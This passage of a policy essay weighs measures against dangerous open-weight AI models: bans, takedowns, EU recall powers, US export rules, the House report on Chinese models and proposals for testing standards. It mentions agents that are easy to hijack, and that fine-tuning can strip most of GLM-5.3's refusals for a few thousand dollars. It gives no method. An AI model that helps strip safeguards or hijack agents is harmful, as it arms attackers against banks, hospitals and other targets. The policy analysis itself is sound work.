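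The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its source code after the attacks. Anyone who had already downloaded the program could keep using it.

### Hazards that no defence can meet in months

Let L be the lag, w the time before defenders hear of the danger, and r the time they need to respond. They can be ready only if

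r < L − w.

If attackers take five months to catch up and defenders are warned after one, a bank that needs two months to update its servers can finish with two months left. A hospital whose scanners run on unsupported software may need years to replace them. In the meantime, it can disconnect the scanners from other networks, which lowers the risk but makes them less convenient to use. Redesigning software to prevent whole classes of flaws also takes years, but would eventually do more good than patching flaws one at a time.

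Defending against biological threats is even harder. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Even the longest lag AISI measured, ten months, would have been too short to develop and release them. DNA screening can be improved more quickly, but even if campaigners meet their goal, it may be 2030 before 80% of suppliers screen orders.

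The lag may also be different in biology. AISI measured it only for hacking and cautions against applying its results to other abilities. Protein-design tools may have no lag, because their developers usually publish them openly from the start, so defenders get no early warning from a closed model.

More time would hardly help defenders against some harms, such as fake sexual images. Schools and police can prepare to respond but can't stop someone from making the images at home. If an upcoming model would make such a harm much worse, the useful time to act is before its developer publishes the weights.

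## Bans, takedowns and legal powers of recall

South Korea's regulators mostly told banks what to repair. A government can also restrict the model itself by blocking the service, getting websites to delete the weights, or forbidding companies to use it. These orders work fairly well on businesses that the government can find and penalize, but are much less effective against copies of the weights on private servers.

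### Blocking an app

On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order.

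The Garante's order made sense as a privacy measure. People who run R1's weights on their own machines send no data to DeepSeek, so the Garante had no reason to object to that use, and anyone in Italy could still download the model.

If the concern had been a dangerous capability, the same order would have been nearly useless. It blocked the only version of R1 on which the developer could filter requests and cut off users, but a criminal in Italy could still have run the downloadable version, which nobody could monitor.

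### Removing the files

The best-known takedown of weights is that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway, a New York company, published in 2022. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images, more than 1,000 of them confirmed. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had added safeguards.

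Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face eight months later, in August 2024, without giving a public reason. Some programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working. Other users then uploaded a copy to the same site, noting that they had no connection to Runway, and the programs needed only the new address to work again.

The dataset was easier to repair. LAION, the German nonprofit behind it, took it offline and released a cleaned version the same August. Developers can train new models on the cleaned version, but models already trained on the original remain unchanged.

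Hugging Face could have been stricter by computing a fingerprint of each uploaded file and refusing any that matched a banned one. This would have blocked exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a slightly modified model would have got through. The site also has no control over file-sharing networks.

How quickly a model is taken down probably matters more than how strict the ban is. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, which takes about 35 hours on a decent home connection of 100 megabits per second. If a site removed it on the first day, many of those downloads would be interrupted. But a data centre with a connection a hundred times faster could finish in about 20 minutes, and anyone with a complete copy can share it again.

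It is also unclear how far the law obliges hosting sites to act. War on the Rocks raises the question of whether platforms like Hugging Face should bear some legal responsibility. It suggests that the US Commerce Department treat model-sharing sites as part of the country's technology supply chain and require them to document where models come from and scan for signs of deliberate tampering. These measures would help companies avoid sabotaged models but would do little about GLM-5.3, because the version Z.ai published is dangerous without any tampering.

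### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to meet its ordinary legal duties or, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU, to take measures to reduce that risk.

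Elsewhere, the Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market. Recalling it means getting it back from the people who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can withdraw published weights from its own pages, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

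The article uses the word "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The duties began a year earlier, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, but not to Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's V3.1.

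The European Commission has moved carefully so far. It describes technical talks with providers as its AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. But he had been asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI runs those models itself and could switch them off. There is no public sign that the Commission has asked for the recall of an open-weight model.

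If the EU asked Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, Z.ai could close its API to European customers, delete the files from its own download pages and keep the next version out of Europe. It could not disable copies that people had already downloaded. Z.ai might also ignore the request, because a fine is hard to collect from a company with few assets in the EU. The threat of a fine would be much stronger against a developer that earned a lot of money there.

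Article 93 is addressed only to providers, so it is harder to use against a European host. National authorities have separate powers over risky AI systems and could order a company to withdraw a product it had built on GLM-5.3. To act against a site that only stores the file, officials would probably have to use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and someone would have to decide whether model weights can be illegal content. A reputable site might well remove the file if the Commission asked, even without a legal order.

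Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives no power over privately held copies of a model. The Act's duties for users do not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a criminal would ignore them.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model and ask the provider for access. If the model has open weights, the Commission can download them and begin without asking. It can therefore gather evidence quickly, although it can do very little about the model.

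The power would be more useful before the weights are out. Moonshot ran K3 as a service for 11 days before releasing the weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for about 14. A request to restrict availability during that time could have prevented the copies from being made, though an evaluation unit of 36 people would struggle to finish its work in two weeks. Article 93 may offer a way to get more time. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer already in trouble over one model could perhaps promise to give testers a month with the next one before publishing it.

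### What American law can reach

The United States has more legal tools, but most of them control trade with a company, and downloading a free model involves hardly any trade.

American export rules govern what leaves the country, and they exclude software and technology that is already published. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models but explicitly exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. A new version could in theory stop an American developer from publishing weights, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing them in China. Applying it to American developers would also lead to a dispute over free speech, because American courts in the 1990s treated the source code of encryption software as protected expression.

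The Entity List also restricts exports, naming foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. A listing does not block American access to a laboratory's technology, although ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says it would. Z.ai had been listed under its Chinese name, Zhipu, since January 2025, and Americans could still lawfully download GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 when it later released them. The listing made it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips.

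Adding a company to the US Entity List can also make it harder to report flaws to that company. Sending unpublished technical information abroad can count as an export, so a researcher may need a licence to send a listed company the details of a flaw privately, though publishing the same details requires none. When the US listed Huawei in 2019, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that explicitly allowed security researchers to report flaws to Huawei. People who want to warn Z.ai before they publish would benefit from equally clear permission.

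According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property by distilling American models. Full sanctions would bar Americans from paying or contracting with such a company. They might not stop free downloads, because the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which could include model weights.

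Procurement rules have a similar gap. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the administration added Alibaba to a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The list mainly restricts contracts with the Pentagon, but an office can download one of Alibaba's Qwen models without signing a contract with Alibaba. AsiaOne mentions a federal website that used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A procurement ban therefore has to name the models as well as the companies.

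The Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme has the broadest existing power over commercial use. Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, explains in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the department could use it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

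The US Commerce Department could follow either of two precedents to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In June 2024 it banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. If it followed the Kaspersky ban, the department would name developers such as Moonshot one at a time. If it followed the car ban, it would cover developers under Chinese jurisdiction as a group, and could use test results to decide which of their models to restrict, and for which uses.

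### The argument after Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion weights, and its release on 27 July 2026 set off an argument about banning Chinese models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that much of the argument took place in Silicon Valley. In Washington, mainly officials and members of Congress pressed for restrictions, because they feared that cheap Chinese models would make American companies dependent on China. They also objected that developers had built the models partly by distilling American ones. Hacking was a further worry, but seldom the only reason given for restrictions.

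That month, the administration was discussing regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, all of which fall short of an outright ban. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List the year before, according to ChinaTechNews.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed restrictions and told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that people run these models on, so it benefits from their use. Remler also opposed an immediate ban, arguing that it couldn't recall weights people had already downloaded and that, without published evidence, it would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

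Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply to the first objection that a law doesn't have to reach every copy to change what most companies do. A large American cloud provider, for example, would certainly obey it. This is a good argument for a ban meant to prevent dependence on China, but a poor one for a ban meant to stop attacks, because nearly everyone planning an attack would ignore the law.

A ban would also disadvantage law-abiding users. The three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, according to AsiaOne, largely because Chinese models are cheap and good enough. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, so this ranking overstates how much the whole economy relies on Chinese models. American companies publish alternatives, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but these were well behind the best Chinese models.

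By early December the administration had not banned Chinese models or restricted their use by private companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The newsletter writer Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the distillation allegations had not led to a ban or restrictions on the models. The September advisory on distillation contained guidance for American companies on protecting their models, but no prohibitions.

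In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder idea, requiring companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Congress was considering a similar measure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

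The administration did act on chips. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of gaining access to banned Nvidia chips through Thailand. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to close that kind of route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, and for most shipments of such chips to Thailand and four other countries.

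On 24 November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, along with six companies linked to the data-centre firm Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to suspected diversion of chips to China, rather than to Alibaba's models.

### Whose behaviour each measure changes

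These measures can reduce lawful use, hinder attackers, or affect what the developer publishes next. A measure that does one of these well may not do the others at all.

| Measure | Lawful users | Attackers | The developer's next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the app | Lose the service in one country | Can use the weights | Little effect |
| Removal from a hosting site | Have to find another copy | Only casual ones give up | Little effect |
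| EU request to restrict, withdraw or recall | Lose the developer's own service | Keep their copies | Strong effect if the developer needs European customers |
| Entity List and chip controls | Little effect | No effect on existing copies | May come later or be weaker |
| Ban on government use | Agencies and contractors switch models | No effect | Small loss of users |
| Ban on commercial hosting | Businesses switch or run the model themselves | Lose some easy ways to reach it | Loses some income |

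Reducing lawful use of a model can protect the organisations that stop using it. Agents built on R1 were easy to hijack, for example, so a tax office that stops using one is safer. But a hospital that bans GLM-5.3 from its own computers is just as exposed as before to criminals who use the model, so its hacking ability is a weak argument for this sort of ban.

Losing users who don't pay also puts only limited pressure on a developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so their departure would make Alibaba or Moonshot less popular without directly reducing its income. Losing large hosting companies would matter more, because K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models, and has revenue above $20 million a year, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3 commercially. If American hosts couldn't sign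 such agreements, Moonshot would have less to gain from publishing the next model.

Chip controls have the best chance of affecting the next release, but they could encourage developers to publish their weights. Publishing K3's weights let other companies serve customers that Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve, and a developer with even fewer chips has a stronger reason to publish. Feng also reports that Alibaba's and Huawei's own chips could already run K3. Although running a model is easier than training one, Feng's report still suggests that American controls will matter less over time.

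The Chinese government is best placed to stop a Chinese developer from publishing. According to the foreword to the House committees' November report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. It would presumably do so for its own reasons, but such a restriction would do more to prevent new copies in America than any American measure in the table.

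### The House report of 20 November 2026

The House committees on homeland security and on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the findings in a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The committees also looked at whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

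According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only because an outside developer recognised it.

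Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees call them illustrations. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times while another company runs a single download for years. But Chinese models are clearly in wide use, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

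The committees rely mostly on findings about GLM-5.3 from NIST and Anthropic for evidence of dangerous capability. They add that, for an estimated $4,400, someone could reduce GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is more than 20 times what it cost to do the same to Llama 2 in 2023, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee recalls that Congress was warned about both companies in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment. The chairmen admit that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. However, their own evidence suggests that a model is easier to replace. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded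 in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

The foreword also presents the attacks on South Korean banks as an early warning. The attacks are a reason to patch servers faster, but they are weaker evidence about which models American companies such as Airbnb should use for customer service. The attacker probably rented access to DeepSeek's model through a reseller, and no American purchasing decision would have prevented that.

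The report makes 12 recommendations, including a programme to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny notes that the federal ban would have a narrow waiver process.

The recommendations on tracking models are the most useful for warning people. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials". A software bill of materials names the components inside a product, and an AI version would also name the underlying models. If a hospital learned of a new way to hijack agents built on a particular Chinese model, it would need to find out whether it had any, and its suppliers might not know either. Server operators faced a similar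 problem in October, when they had to find out whether they ran PHP.

Every company in the supply chain would have to pass such a list on for it to work. If Anysphere records its Moonshot base model but a software vendor further down the chain leaves it out, a hospital that buys the vendor's software won't learn about the model. Attackers will not report which models they use, so tracking helps defenders find vulnerable agents but not identify who is using GLM-5.3 to write exploits.

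The longest group of recommendations concerns sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Of the report's proposals, these are the most likely to hinder attackers, because a company that learns how intruders got into a competitor can close the same gap whichever model they used, including an American one. Their value depends on how quickly the details reach small organisations, and the South Korean case showed that many of these fail to install even the patches they know about.

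Working with allies and the proposals for permanent rules together get about one page. That seems too little for working with allies, because an American ban would leave hosting companies in Europe and Asia free to offer the same models, and a warning sent only to American hospitals would miss most of the world's hospitals.

### Remler's alternative

In an essay published in August, Remler argues that the United States should test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the tests into standards, and only then restrict models that fail. To show how fast testing and publication could be, Remler cites the joint assessment of K3, which British and American testers published within days of the launch. Remler wants close allies to do such assessments routinely, building on a network of ten governments that already share methods, and to bring in others such as India, Poland and Taiwan.

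Remler saw the American testers examine DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, and the essay says the results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Withholding the results didn't give anyone time to repair R1. If the tests included hijacking, as the assessment published in September did, businesses connected R1 to their email for most of 2025 without a warning the government could have given them. Publishing faster would require a clear instruction and money, and Remler estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

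The standards would begin as voluntary guidelines from NIST. Cloud providers and large customers might adopt them first, and government contracts could later make them compulsory, as they did for defence contractors with a NIST guideline on protecting sensitive government information. Remler reports that Microsoft is the only large provider to have publicly claimed to test a Chinese model it hosts, DeepSeek-R1, and that Microsoft's documentation now says it has not evaluated such models and leaves testing to the customer. A common standard would at least tell the customer what to check. Remler objects to the labelling idea on similar grounds, since a notice that a website uses Qwen means little to someone who can't look up how Qwen performed.

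The choice of tests is more doubtful. Remler wants one standard for open and closed models, covering resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, hidden backdoors, and political alignment with a foreign adversary. Tests for hijacking and backdoors make sense for anyone buying a model. But testing resistance to jailbreaks is of little use for open-weight models, American or Chinese, because users can remove their refusals. None of the four tests measures how much harm a model can do in an attacker's hands. Remler also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, which will make it harder to persuade Beijing, or sceptical allies, that the standard is neutral.

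If models fail, Remler would use the ICTS powers to restrict hosting and particular uses. This is more careful than an immediate ban, and the House chairmen's proposals would be easier to defend if they waited for the same evidence. But American hosts can monitor their customers and help investigators. If the law forbids them to offer K3, most honest customers will switch to another model, while the others can run K3 privately or buy access in a country with looser checks. A rule that let American companies host such models only if they monitored their use would preserve more of this oversight.
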